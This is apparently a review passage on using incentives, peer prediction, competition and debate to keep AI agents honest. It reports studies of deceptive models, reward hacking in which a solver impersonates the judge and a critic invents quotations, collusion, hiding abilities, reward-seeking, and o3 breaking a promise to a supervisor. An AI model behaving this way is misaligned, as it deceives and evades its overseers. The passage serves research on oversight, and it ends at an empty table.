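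Like the VCG proof, this one considers only one agent lying at a time. If both inspectors always report high, each scores 7/9, compared with an average of 2/3 for honesty, and every flawed release goes ahead. Either agent could gain by breaking this deal and reporting low, so they would need some way to trust each other. They need no trust if one always reports high and the other always reports low. This is a bad equilibrium, in which neither can gain by switching and no software is ever released. Bergemann and colleagues suggest that a guarantee about every equilibrium could also help deter collusion.

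### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) tried a version of this idea on real models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*. They avoid having to know each agent's beliefs by using another language model, the expert, to estimate them. Several participant models answer a question. The expert estimates how likely one participant's answer is, first without and then with a second participant's answer in view. The second participant's score is the natural logarithm of the later probability minus that of the earlier one, so nobody needs to know the correct answer to compute it. A participant scores about 1.4 if its answer raises the probability from 10% to 40%, and about −0.7 if its answer misleads the expert and lowers the probability from 10% to 5%.

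Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models share the same starting beliefs about how answers are distributed, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher reward. If starting beliefs differ, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium when there are enough participants and experts and both are drawn from the same varied population.

In their main training experiment, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers, in which one answer had a high peer score and the other a low one. The model recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many. Training worked less well with grades from a model that judged the answers directly, even when that judge had 7 billion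 parameters.

They also tested whether the scores could distinguish honest from deceptive versions of the same model. Direct judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than 100 times. An expert with 360 million parameters gave the honest version of a 7-billion-parameter model the higher score on 78.5% of questions. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert can't work out the answer alone, so it relies more on what it reads, and lies harm its predictions more. The pattern isn't perfectly regular, though, since a 3-billion-parameter expert gave the honest version of the same model the higher score on only 44.3% of questions, which is below chance.

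The method worked best where answers have a definite structure. Across topics in mathematics, average peer scores had a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy, compared with 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. This is a problem because mathematical answers are usually easy to check, and people most need help judging AI systems on questions where they aren't.

Deceptive participants could also win if there were enough of them. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest answers scored higher when one participant lied, but deceptive answers scored higher when two or three did. Honest answers fared better with a much smaller expert, though results were mixed when three of the four lied. Qiu and colleagues say their theorems don't cover collusion.

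Most of the deceptive models lied because a prompt told them to, although the results were similar for a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback. The training experiment made high-scoring answers more likely, but no model in it considered a reward and decided to be honest to get it. The experiments are therefore good evidence that peer scores can serve as a training signal for truthful answers, but much weaker evidence that an agent with settled goals of its own would tell the truth to earn a high score.

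### Making two biases cancel

Peer scoring rewards agents for their reports. Bergemann and colleagues also show how rewards could be based on actions alone, by making each agent's reward depend on what the other does.

Suppose two agents each report the value of a house to a human. Both know the true value, but one wants to report 1 unit too much and the other 1 unit too little, so their biases are 1 and −1. The human's loss is the sum of the squared errors. Without any scheme, each agent reports the value it prefers, and the loss is 1 + 1 = 2.

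Suppose the human knows that the biases are equal and opposite, but not how large they are or which agent has which. The rewards proposed by Bergemann and colleagues then reduce to a fine on disagreement. A parameter η (eta) sets the strictness of the fine. At η = 0.1, each agent loses 4.5 times the squared difference between the two estimates. The first agent now reports 0.1 too much and the second 0.1 too little. If either moved further towards its preferred estimate, the extra fine would outweigh the gain. In general, with biases b₁ and b₂, the human's loss is

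(η²/2) × (b₂ − b₁)².

Here that is 0.005 × 4 = 0.02, a hundredth of the original loss. A smaller η brings the loss as close to zero as the human likes, without the human having to know the value of the house. The equilibrium is also unique, which peer scoring cannot offer.

The result depends on knowing how the two biases are related. In the general version, the relationship can be any known curve along which one agent's bias falls as the other's rises, and both are zero at the same point. The gap between the agents' actions then reveals both biases, and the rewards correct for them.

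If both agents are in fact biased by 1 in the same direction, they agree, incur no fine, and the human's loss stays at 2. Two models from the same developer may well share a bias in this way. If the biases are 1 and −0.5, the same fine pulls both estimates towards an error of 0.25, the average of the two biases. The loss falls from 1.25 to about 0.14, but a stricter fine can't bring it below 0.125. Bergemann and colleagues say that real biases may not lie on any such curve, and they leave the best design for that case open.

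### A biased monitor

Their last example is closer to AI companies' practice of having a weaker but more trusted model watch a stronger one. In the spending story, suppose the strong agent overspends by 30 with some probability and otherwise not at all. A monitor can see which is the case but can't do the job itself. The monitor is also biased and would like the agent to overspend by 10.

The owner can let the monitor approve or reject the agent, limit the amounts the agent may spend, or design the agent's rewards. The monitor always prefers more power, because it uses that power to bring spending closer to its own ideal, but giving it more power is not always best for the owner. Under the paper's formulas, the owner does best with approval alone if the chance of a biased agent is below about 9%, and with letting the monitor limit the amounts if the chance is between about 9% and 12%. Above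 that, the owner does best to let the monitor design the rewards, even though this means overspending by 10 on every job.

Bergemann and colleagues then design a menu of rewards from which even a biased monitor will choose what the owner wants. If the monitor misstates the agent's bias, the reward it picks leads the agent to take extreme actions that the monitor dislikes even more than the owner's ideal action. For a monitor with a bias of at most 10, these would include spending more than 156 credits on a job that needs at most 100. The owner only needs to know an upper limit on the monitor's bias.

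In the model, the monitor measures the agent's bias perfectly, so the threat never has to be carried out. A real monitor makes mistakes, and if an honest mistake led it to underestimate the bias by 5, the agent would take the extreme action on 5% of jobs. That might be acceptable for a spending limit, but a designer could hardly use a dangerous action as the threat.

### One round or many

In all these examples the designer sets the rules once, a limit that Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge. They can treat a long series of actions as one large action, but a real designer may change the rules after seeing how an agent behaves.

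*What transactive energy already knows*, a post in the economics newsletter Knowledge Problem, mainly criticizes the model for giving the designer fixed beliefs, with nothing to correct the rules if those beliefs are wrong. The post instead proposes a market whose prices keep adjusting. In a year-long trial on the Olympic Peninsula in the United States, devices in more than a hundred homes bid for electricity, and the price rose whenever demand approached the capacity of the local line. Households on the real-time price saved 27% on their bills, and peak demand fell by 15 to 17%. But a meter shows an overloaded line within minutes, whereas harm from an AI agent may stay hidden for much longer, and after a catastrophe there is no next round in which to adjust.

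Tian extends the theory to many rounds, which gives the designer a new kind of reward. An agent that behaves well today can receive wider permissions tomorrow, so it has a reason to behave even if it doesn't value money. Tian still assumes that the designer commits at the start to how the rules will change in response to later events. That commitment is hard to combine with the freedom to correct mistakes. If an agent expects its owner to tighten the rules after discovering what it can do, it has a reason to hide its abilities, starting with the first test, even if the current rules reward it for showing them.

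## Competition between differently misaligned systems

A doctor who asks a drug company's AI system for advice may hear too much about that company's drugs. She could do better by also consulting a rival company's system. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* to argue that several misaligned systems can serve a person as well as one aligned system would. If so, having many AI systems could make safety easier. The approach also requires less of the designer than the reward schemes of Bergemann and colleagues, since nobody has to set the systems' rewards or know how their biases are related.

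### Two advisers with opposite biases

Suppose 60% of a doctor's patients need drug A and 40% need drug B. The doctor can't tell which patient needs which, but two AI advisers can. The doctor and both advisers each score 1 point for every patient who gets the right drug. Adviser A also gets 2 points whenever the doctor prescribes drug A, and adviser B also gets 2 points whenever the doctor prescribes drug B.

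| | Doctor | Adviser A | Adviser B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prescribes A, correctly** | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| **Prescribes B, correctly** | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| **Prescribes A, wrongly** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Prescribes B, wrongly** | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Each adviser first commits to a policy for what it will say about each kind of patient. The doctor tries both policies and then relies on the adviser whose policy gives her the higher average score.

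If adviser A is the only one, it does best by recommending drug A for everybody. The doctor learns nothing from this, so she prescribes A to everyone and is right 60% of the time. The adviser's average payoff is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.6, whereas telling the truth would give it 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2.

If adviser B is added and the doctor keeps prescribing A to everyone, B averages only 0.6. If B tells the truth, she switches to B's advice and is always right, and B averages 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8. Adviser A can't win her back with slanted advice, because it can't make her any more accurate.

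No outcome in which the doctor is sometimes wrong can be an equilibrium. Every patient gets exactly one drug, so the advisers' payoffs always add up to twice the doctor's score plus 2. That total is 4 if she is always right and lower if she isn't. So if she is sometimes wrong, at least one adviser is getting less than it would if she knew the truth, and it gains by telling her.

### The general condition

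In the general game, a user chooses an action *a*, and the result also depends on a state of the world *y*, about which the advisers have information she lacks. Write u(a, y) for her utility and Uᵢ(a, y) for adviser i's, all on a scale from 0 to 1. Collina and colleagues assume that there are weights wᵢ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c such that for every action and state

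|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε.

In other words, some weighted mix of the advisers' utilities is within ε of the user's, apart from a constant. Mathematicians call the set of all such mixes the convex hull. In the drug example, weights of one half and a constant of −1 reproduce the doctor's score exactly, so ε is 0. (The example's payoffs go up to 3, but rescaling them changes nothing.)

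When a user tests the advisers and picks one, the theorem guarantees that in every equilibrium she does at most 2ε worse than she would with a perfectly aligned adviser. Suppose she did worse. Any adviser could then win her over by switching to the policy an aligned adviser would use. In equilibrium no adviser gains by switching, so the weighted mix of their utilities wouldn't rise either. But the mix is within ε of her own utility before and after the switch, so she could gain at most 2ε, which contradicts the assumption that she was more than 2ε worse off.

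The result holds in every equilibrium, unlike most guarantees in mechanism design. The user doesn't need to know the weights or which adviser has which bias. A second theorem gives the same bound when she talks to all the advisers before each decision, provided an aligned adviser could have taught her which action was best.

The advisers have to respond to one another. Collina and colleagues show this with a prosecutor who gains from convictions and a defence lawyer who gains from acquittals. Their utilities add up to the judge's, and two-thirds of defendants are guilty. If each lawyer argues as though the other didn't exist, the judge reaches the right verdict in only two-thirds of cases, even after hearing both. Asking several chatbots the same question therefore isn't enough if each developer ignores its rivals.

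### When every adviser has the same bias

Suppose instead that both advisers get the 2 extra points for drug A. If neither says anything useful, the doctor prescribes A to everyone and is right 60% of the time, and each adviser averages 2.6. Telling the truth would reduce that average to 2.2, so neither does it. Adding eight more advisers of the same kind wouldn't help. There is another equilibrium in which both tell the truth, because neither can mislead her while the other is honest, but both advisers prefer the one in which they say nothing useful. The theorem gives the doctor no guarantee here because any mix of the advisers' utilities favours drug A.

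The case for many systems therefore depends on how different their biases are. Drug companies have opposing interests, but Collina and colleagues also suggest that differences could arise by accident, if developers all aim at the user's goals and miss in random directions. For a given tolerance ε and chance of failure δ, an equal mix is good enough when the number of models exceeds

ln(2 × actions × states / δ) / (2ε²).

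With 10 actions, 10 states, a tolerance of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, that comes to 415 models. Their errors must also be independent and average out to zero. A few developers who train on much the same text are unlikely to produce 415 models with independent errors, and copies of one model add little if they behave alike.

The experiments give some support for the condition. In one, the language model GPT-4.1 mini stood in for the user by judging 1,000 ethical scenarios as an "everyday person". The advisers were the same model given 100 rephrasings of that prompt. The best mix of advisers had a mean squared error about 52% lower than the best single adviser's. In a second test, the target was real people's average film ratings, and the best mix cut the error by about 75%. Collina and colleagues also compared real people's survey answers with those of nine language models, and again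 a mix usually matched a person better than any single model.

But a simple average of the 100 film advisers did worse than the best individual. Independent errors would mostly have cancelled out, so these advisers must have had some errors in common. If all the ratings were too high by the same amount, the constant c would remove that error, but other shared errors can remain in every mix.

The experiments also measure average error, while the condition limits the largest error over all actions and states. A somewhat weaker condition would be enough for the proof, which only uses outcomes that occur in equilibrium or under an aligned adviser's policy. Still, a mix that predicts film ratings well could be badly wrong about whether to let an AI system copy itself to another computer. If every adviser wants the user to say yes, competition gives none of them a reason to warn her.

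Collina and colleagues also computed the equilibria of small markets with up to six advisers. Even in the worst equilibrium, the user did at least as well as the theorem predicts, and in most cases adding a second adviser helped her considerably. These simulations assume perfectly rational advisers, so they don't show that real developers or models would find the same strategies.

### One model for many users

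Most AI systems serve many people who want different things. A follow-up paper, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), proves that a similar guarantee holds for each user if providers can tailor their models to individuals and a version of the mix condition holds for each user. The guarantee can fail if each provider must offer everyone the same model.

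The counterexample has two providers and two users. One of 20 options is right, and each user gets 1 for choosing it, 0 for a wrong choice and 0.1 for doing nothing. The first provider gets 1/3 if user 1 chooses correctly and 2/3 if user 2 does nothing. The second provider has the same preferences with the users swapped. A public model that reveals the right option informs both users, which gives each provider 1/3. If both models are useless, both users do nothing, since a random guess gets 0.05 on average, and each provider gets 2/3. Neither provider gains by informing the users, so useless models are an equilibrium in which each user gets 0.1 instead of 1. With personal models, the first provider would inform user 1, the second would inform user 2, and both users would get 1.

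When Collina and colleagues tested their conditions on survey data, the condition for personal models held fairly well, though some groups of people were harder to match than others. The stricter condition they use for shared models had errors about 40% larger. But personal models have a disadvantage that the theory doesn't cover, which is that a user whose model is different from everyone else's can't learn much from other people's experience with the product.

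### Can the user tell which adviser is better?

The doctor in the example could compare the advisers because she eventually saw which patients recovered. A user who can't check the results has no reliable way to choose, and competition may then favour whichever adviser is most persuasive. Employees with weaker agents in Anthropic's marketplace didn't notice they were getting worse deals. An adviser could also behave well during the trial period and change afterwards. The theorem excludes this by assuming that each adviser sticks to its policy.

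Collina and colleagues acknowledge that they assume users draw the right conclusions from what they hear, and that the advisers reach equilibrium in a highly complex game. They also have a version for a user who makes mistakes but is more likely to choose better actions. In it, she and the advisers exchange estimates of how good each action is, and her information and theirs must overlap in a particular way. But the bounds are very loose. To guarantee that her estimates are within 0.1 of the right values in 95% of conversations about just two actions, the proof needs about 120 trillion rounds. Real conversations might need far fewer, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

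### Debate

If the user can't check an adviser's work, a second adviser could do some of the checking. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training two AI systems to debate each other in front of a human judge. Each system's only goal is to win, and one side's win is the other's loss, so the game is zero-sum. The researchers hoped honesty would be the best strategy because "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

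Debate works only if the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood, which is a separate assumption that the theorem about mixes doesn't establish. Unlike the drug advisers, who cared a little about giving patients the right treatment, debaters care only about the verdict, so no mix of their payoffs favours a correct verdict over an incorrect one.

In some cases it clearly is. Suppose two debaters disagree about the result of a calculation with 1,000 steps. One states the halfway result, and the other says which half contains the error. They then split that half in the same way. After ten rounds they have narrowed the dispute to a single step, which the judge can check without following the rest.

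Later theorists studied how much computing power an honest debater needs to win. In 2024, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras analyzed debates in which the honest side has limited computing power and the judge answers only a limited number of questions. In 2025 they turned to obfuscation, where a dishonest debater hides an error in an argument so complicated that its opponent can't find it. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) points out that debate's formal guarantees still depend on a correct and unbiased judge.

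Real judges make mistakes, and training can teach a model to exploit those mistakes. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether an opponent reduces reward hacking in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), where one AI system's judgments serve as the reward for training another.

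Researchers trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. In the debate version, one copy of the model wrote a solution and another wrote a short critique. The judge then voted eight times on whether the answer was correct. If six votes favoured the solution, the solver scored 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The judge never saw the correct answers, which the researchers used only to measure accuracy.

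Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and did so in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete. With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer and the solver's accuracy stayed close to its peak.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
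| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by using a judge instead of the correct answers. The gain was small, at two percentage points, but Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy didn't collapse, because developers without the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

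Both debaters used the same underlying model and differed because their rewards were opposed, so debate doesn't need models that already have different biases. Some critics had a prompt telling them to confirm correct solutions, but training on these rewards led them to attack those solutions anyway.

The same incentives led the critic to manipulate the judge. In early experiments without a word limit, critics wrote long attacks and won almost every debate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that accuracy then collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but a critic may need more space to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and shortening its replies, critics invented quotations from the solutions. Letting the solver reply made up for much of the judge's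 weakness.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept some dishonesty from the critic because they keep only the solver after training. That is reasonable if the critic's attacks make the solver more accurate, as they did here. But another experiment casts doubt on the idea that truth has an advantage. When Kenton and colleagues rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, the critic improved only slowly, although one trained just to classify solutions learned to classify them well.

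The judge also needs some ability of its own. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debate on code, logic and mathematics and found that it helped weak judges only if they were above a certain level of capability. Mathematics is a favourable subject for debate, as it was for peer prediction, and a judge may find it much harder to tell a good argument from a merely plausible one when the question is whether a research plan is safe. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that already misaligned debaters could easily collude to fool the judge.

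### Developers, models and actions

Collina and colleagues mostly treat the companies that build AI systems as the players. A company that loses customers can change its model, but the proof works only if the company can offer what an aligned adviser would. A drug company that slanted its model's advice can do this by removing the slant. A developer whose model gives bad advice because training went wrong may not know how to fix it, even if it wants its customers back. Competition is therefore better suited to correcting developers' bad incentives than their technical failures.

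The players could also be the AI systems themselves, if they choose their own policies. A capable misaligned system may well be able to give the same advice as an aligned one. But it may change its behaviour from one conversation to the next, which would violate the assumption of a fixed policy. Collina and colleagues say that models that don't assume commitment may become more relevant as agents remember more and adapt over time.

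In all these games, an adviser can affect the world only by influencing what the user does. Adviser B had to tell the truth because it couldn't prescribe drug B itself. An agent with access to the doctor's ordering system could order drug B without persuading her. The coupled rewards of Bergemann and colleagues cover agents that act for themselves, but they again require a designer who controls the rewards. A user can still replace an agent that has a bad record with a competitor, which gives agents that want to be hired again a reason to behave. But that threat does little to stop an agent that can get what it wants with a single action.

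## Whether AI agents respond to incentives as the theory assumes

A fee of 3 points stops an AI assistant from booking every table in town only if three conditions hold. First, the assistant must consistently prefer keeping points to losing them, from one booking to the next. Second, it must work out that the fees for booking every table outweigh the benefit. Third, the points must matter to it. Researchers have tested the first two conditions fairly directly, but the third is harder to test.

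### Stable preferences

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for stable preferences in 23 language models. They collected 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and asked each model which of two it would prefer. They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options, since a model may favour whichever comes first.

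If a model has stable preferences, a score for each outcome should predict its choices. The researchers gave each outcome x an average score μ(x) and a spread σ(x), which allows for inconsistent answers. The predicted chance that the model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x scores 1 point more than y and both have a spread of 1, the chance is 76%.

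Such scores fitted the answers of larger models better. Larger models also had fewer circular preferences, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. Some models valued AI systems above people, so consistent preferences are not necessarily good ones.

*Incoherent Values?* (2026) describes a harder test. The researchers took 100 of the same outcomes and wrote three better and three worse versions of each. One set of seven versions ranges from a person feeling a faint flicker of contentment to the same person feeling happier than ever before. When models compared two versions from the same set, they preferred the better one 97.3% of the time. The researchers then compared every version with unrelated alternatives. As an outcome improves, a model should never become less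 likely to choose it over the same alternative, but on average the models passed this test only 59.5% of the time. For example, GLM-4.5 Hybrid became less likely to choose a person's happiness over saving an alligator when the happiness rose from mild to ordinary.

Model size did not determine the pass rate either. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters passed 60% of the time, while GPT-5.4 passed 59% in one setting and 41% in another. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, at 80%. Models generally did better when they reasoned before answering.

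The test is strict, and some of the failures may be noise. The alligator comparison used 20 trials per step, so a model whose true chance of choosing an option rose from 50% to 55% would appear to move the wrong way about a third of the time. But if the inconsistency is real, it matters for incentives, because a designer who doubles a fine expects it to deter at least as well as before. An agent deciding whether to pay has to weigh the fine against something different in kind, such as a table for its user, and the models were least consistent in comparisons like that.

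### Choices that earn the most points

An experimenter can also give a model a goal and test whether it chooses well. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told six models to maximise their own points in four social dilemmas. The first was the prisoner's dilemma. In the second, three players could contribute to a common pot, and each point contributed returned half a point to every player. In the third, two players each named a price from $2 to $5. Both received the lower price, but whoever had named it got $2 extra and the other lost $2, so each had an incentive to undercut the other by a dollar. The fourth was a game of trust between an investor and a partner who could keep the proceeds.

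The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, the small model Qwen3-30B, and the older GPT-4o. All except GPT-4o defected almost every time. The theory predicts this, because the models were told to earn points in games that reward defection.

Tewolde and colleagues then added mechanisms that make cooperation in each player's interest. These are easiest to understand in their version of the prisoner's dilemma, where both players get 2 points if they both cooperate and 1 point if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 points and the other player gets 0.

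In the repeated game, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round, so a game lasted five rounds on average. Suppose a player's partner cooperates until the player defects, and then defects forever. Cooperating earns 2 × 5 = 10 points on average. Defecting at once earns 3 points and then 1 in each later round, or 3 + 4 = 7 on average. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, and remains one as long as the chance of another round is at least 50%.

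In the reputation setting, players changed partners every round but could see each new partner's past behavior. In one version, they could also see the records of that partner's earlier partners.

With mediation, players could let a program choose for them. A good program cooperates if both players use it and defects if only one uses it. A player then loses nothing by using it, and gains if the other player does too.

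Contracts moved points between players based on their actions. If a lone defector must give its victim 2 points, the defector ends up with 1 instead of 3, and the victim gets 2 instead of 0. Cooperating is then better whatever the other player does. The models proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on which to use.

In the results, 0 stands for the payoff when everybody defects and 1 for the payoff when everybody cooperates. The last column shows the average after a simulation in which models that earned more became more common.

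| Mechanism | Average score | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller version of reputation can all support cooperation in equilibrium. The theorem applies whenever some outcome is better for every player than an equilibrium of the original game, provided that further rounds are likely enough for the mechanisms that depend on them. It doesn't explain why contracts did more than three times as well as the fuller reputation system. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that contracts are easier to understand because they state the new payoffs, whereas a player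 has to interpret a history and guess what it predicts. He adds that other versions of the same mechanisms might rank differently. Everyone defecting is still an equilibrium under all the mechanisms, so even perfectly rational players could have scored 0.

Some of the models' choices are hard to explain as responses to incentives. In games with a reputation mechanism, models cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history. They also cooperated more when further rounds were less likely, even though a good reputation is less valuable then. GPT-4o sometimes identified one option as best but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

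The simulation shows that not every model has to reason well for incentives to work. If users switch to whichever model earns most, the mechanisms can favour cooperative models, much as competition removes badly run firms. But the simulation only changed how common each of the six models was. Training a model specifically to earn points might produce one that finds a loophole in the contracts.

Contracts and mediators generally produced good results, and the models most often explained their choices by their own payoffs and the logic of equilibrium. This suggests that current models can follow an incentive when someone gives them a goal and the rules are clear.

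### Mechanisms added to a story

Real agents seldom see a table of payoffs, so *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) turns games into stories about dangerous situations. The work started with 1,612 risks from an MIT database, 604 of which involved several parties whose choices affect one another. GPT-5.1 wrote the stories and filtered out poor ones, leaving 1,535. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same decision. Others concern election manipulation, drug trials and the release of badly tested AI systems.

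Each story has the structure of one of six games. Each model played against itself, and the researchers counted how often the pair of choices gave the highest total payoff. The table shows the average for 15 models.

| Game | Stories | Best total outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 490 | 47% |
| Chicken (disaster if neither gives way) | 379 | 77% |
| Stag hunt (cooperating is best, but risky alone) | 317 | 57% |
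| Coordination (any matching choice will do) | 180 | 80% |
| Battle of the sexes (both want to match, but on different options) | 141 | 47% |
| No conflict | 28 | 100% |
| **All stories** | **1,535** | **61%** |

Claude Opus 4.5 reached the best outcome in 87% of stories and Qwen3-30B in 33%. The models differed most in the prisoner's dilemma, where Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated with itself in 98% of stories and Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 2%.

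A high score in that game is good for the people in the story, but it is evidence against the assumption that agents maximise their own payoffs, because a payoff-maximiser would defect every time. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories and showed only the payoffs, the models chose the equilibrium in 91% of prisoner's dilemmas, and Claude Opus 4.5 went from cooperating almost always to never cooperating. The model may have given weight to the welfare of the people in the stories, or it may have treated the bare table as a game theory exercise. Either way, a designer needs to know both the payoffs and how the model will interpret the situation to predict what it will do.

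The researchers then tested five mechanisms on six models by adding a few sentences to each story, in four different wordings. The "desired action" below is the one that is part of the outcome the researchers wanted.

| Mechanism | What the added text tells the model | Changes its own payoffs? |
|---|---|---|
| Message | The other party says it will take the desired action | No |
| Contract | A binding agreement commits the other party to the desired action | No |
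| Mediator | A respected mediator recommends the desired action | No |
| Penalty | The model will pay heavily unless it takes the desired action | Yes |
| Payment | The other party will pay the model to take the desired action | Yes |

Without a mechanism, these six models reached the best outcome 62% of the time. The mediator raised that rate by 31 percentage points and the contract raised it by 3, with the other three mechanisms in between. The gains also varied by model, averaging 31 points across the mechanisms for DeepSeek V3.2 and only 4 for GPT-5 Mini.

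The contract result differs from the one from Tewolde and colleagues, where contracts worked best, because their contracts changed the payoffs of every player who accepted. The contract in the stories binds only the other party, so in a prisoner's dilemma the model still does better by defecting. In chicken, it does better by going straight if the other player is sure to swerve. Both players received the same assurance about each other, so both often went straight. Collisions rose from 6% of cases to 38% with the contract and to 26% with messages. In these cases the models followed the incentives quite well, and the mechanism caused the problem.

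The mediator's success is weaker evidence that the models respond to incentives than it looks. Its advice didn't change any payoffs, and in a prisoner's dilemma a selfish player would ignore it. The models may have just done what an authority in the prompt recommended. The penalties and payments could have worked the same way, because the text announcing them also made clear which action the researchers wanted. Penalizing the desired action would help separate the two explanations, since an obedient model and a selfish one would then behave differently.

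### Copies that choose alike

The theory can fail even for agents that respond well to incentives if their choices are linked. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports several experiments in which copies of the company's Claude models behaved almost identically. When 30 agents began building a computer game together, 18 named their code branches "mvp-game-loop". Agents free to write a story on any subject repeatedly chose the title "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could talk to one another settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

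In a Nash equilibrium, no party could gain by changing its own choice *alone*, but two copies that reason in the same way from the same information may never choose differently. In the original booking game, if one copy grabs every table, so does the other, so they can only get 3 points each or 1 each. A copy that understood this could hold back even without a fee, but if each copy treats the other's choice as fixed, both will grab and get 1.

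Similarity could therefore help agents cooperate, but current models don't seem to use it sensibly. Tewolde reports that models generally cooperated more when an experimenter told them their partner was similar, but it made little difference whether the similarity score came from a relevant test or an arbitrary one. The models also tended to overestimate how similar they were to others.

Linked choices also weaken the designer's safeguards. Suppose three inspectors each miss 10% of flaws. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss a given flaw only 0.1% of the time, but three copies that make identical mistakes will all miss it 10% of the time. Similarly, an enforcer that can penalize one offender at a time may fail when every agent offends at once. In another Anthropic experiment, agents that shared a queue for computing jobs all tried to get ahead by sending constant requests.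 In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

None of this requires an agreement, so a ban on communication wouldn't prevent it. Mixing different models might help, and Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude. When Cobben and colleagues combined the answers of different models, the pairs did 6 percentage points better in the battle of the sexes, where two copies often insist on the same thing, but 13 points worse in the prisoner's dilemma, because cooperative models were paired with models that defected.

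### A reward the agent cares about

Apart from Anthropic's job queue, the stakes in these experiments were mostly words or points. Models that ignored a fine in a story lost no money, and nobody tried to evade the contracts. The experiments show that a model can understand a rule and often choose what the rule rewards. For an obedient agent, that is fairly good evidence about real use, because its goals there also come from instructions. A shopping agent told to spend as little as possible will treat a fee as a cost because its user has to pay it.

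We can infer much less from this evidence about an agent with a goal of its own, which is the case that matters most for safety. Telling a model to maximise points gives it the preference that a designer would otherwise have to discover. An agent that secretly wants something else might follow the rules in a test because nothing it cares about is at stake. Cobben and colleagues found signs in only 0.34% of cases of a model's written reasoning that it had recognised the test and changed its behaviour, but a model can act on a suspicion without writing it down.

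In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) came closer to identifying a model's goals. They studied reward-seeking, which means acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's work, for example in training. A reward-seeking model is hard to recognise because it behaves just like an aligned one as long as the grader rewards what people want.

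Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether a grader's wishes carry more weight with models than users' wishes by giving models false beliefs about both. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If each copy writes in the style it believes the grader prefers, the grader's wishes must carry more weight. The preferences had to conflict because a model that learned only what the grader likes might assume that users like it too. The researchers did not put these beliefs in the prompt because a model might not believe them or might recognise a test. In one trial that did use the prompt, a model sided with users because it thought graders would reward that.

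They first checked the method on models they had deliberately trained to please a grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, and it mostly identified whom each model was trained to please. They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a capabilities training run with no safety training. On average, later versions sided more with the grader on coding style. There was little or no such change in conflicts between users, OpenAI's leadership and European law.

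In the most striking test, which involved honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, but it could finish its task only by using that tool. One copy of the model believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other believed that the grader rewarded honesty and that the leadership wanted the task finished.

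| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
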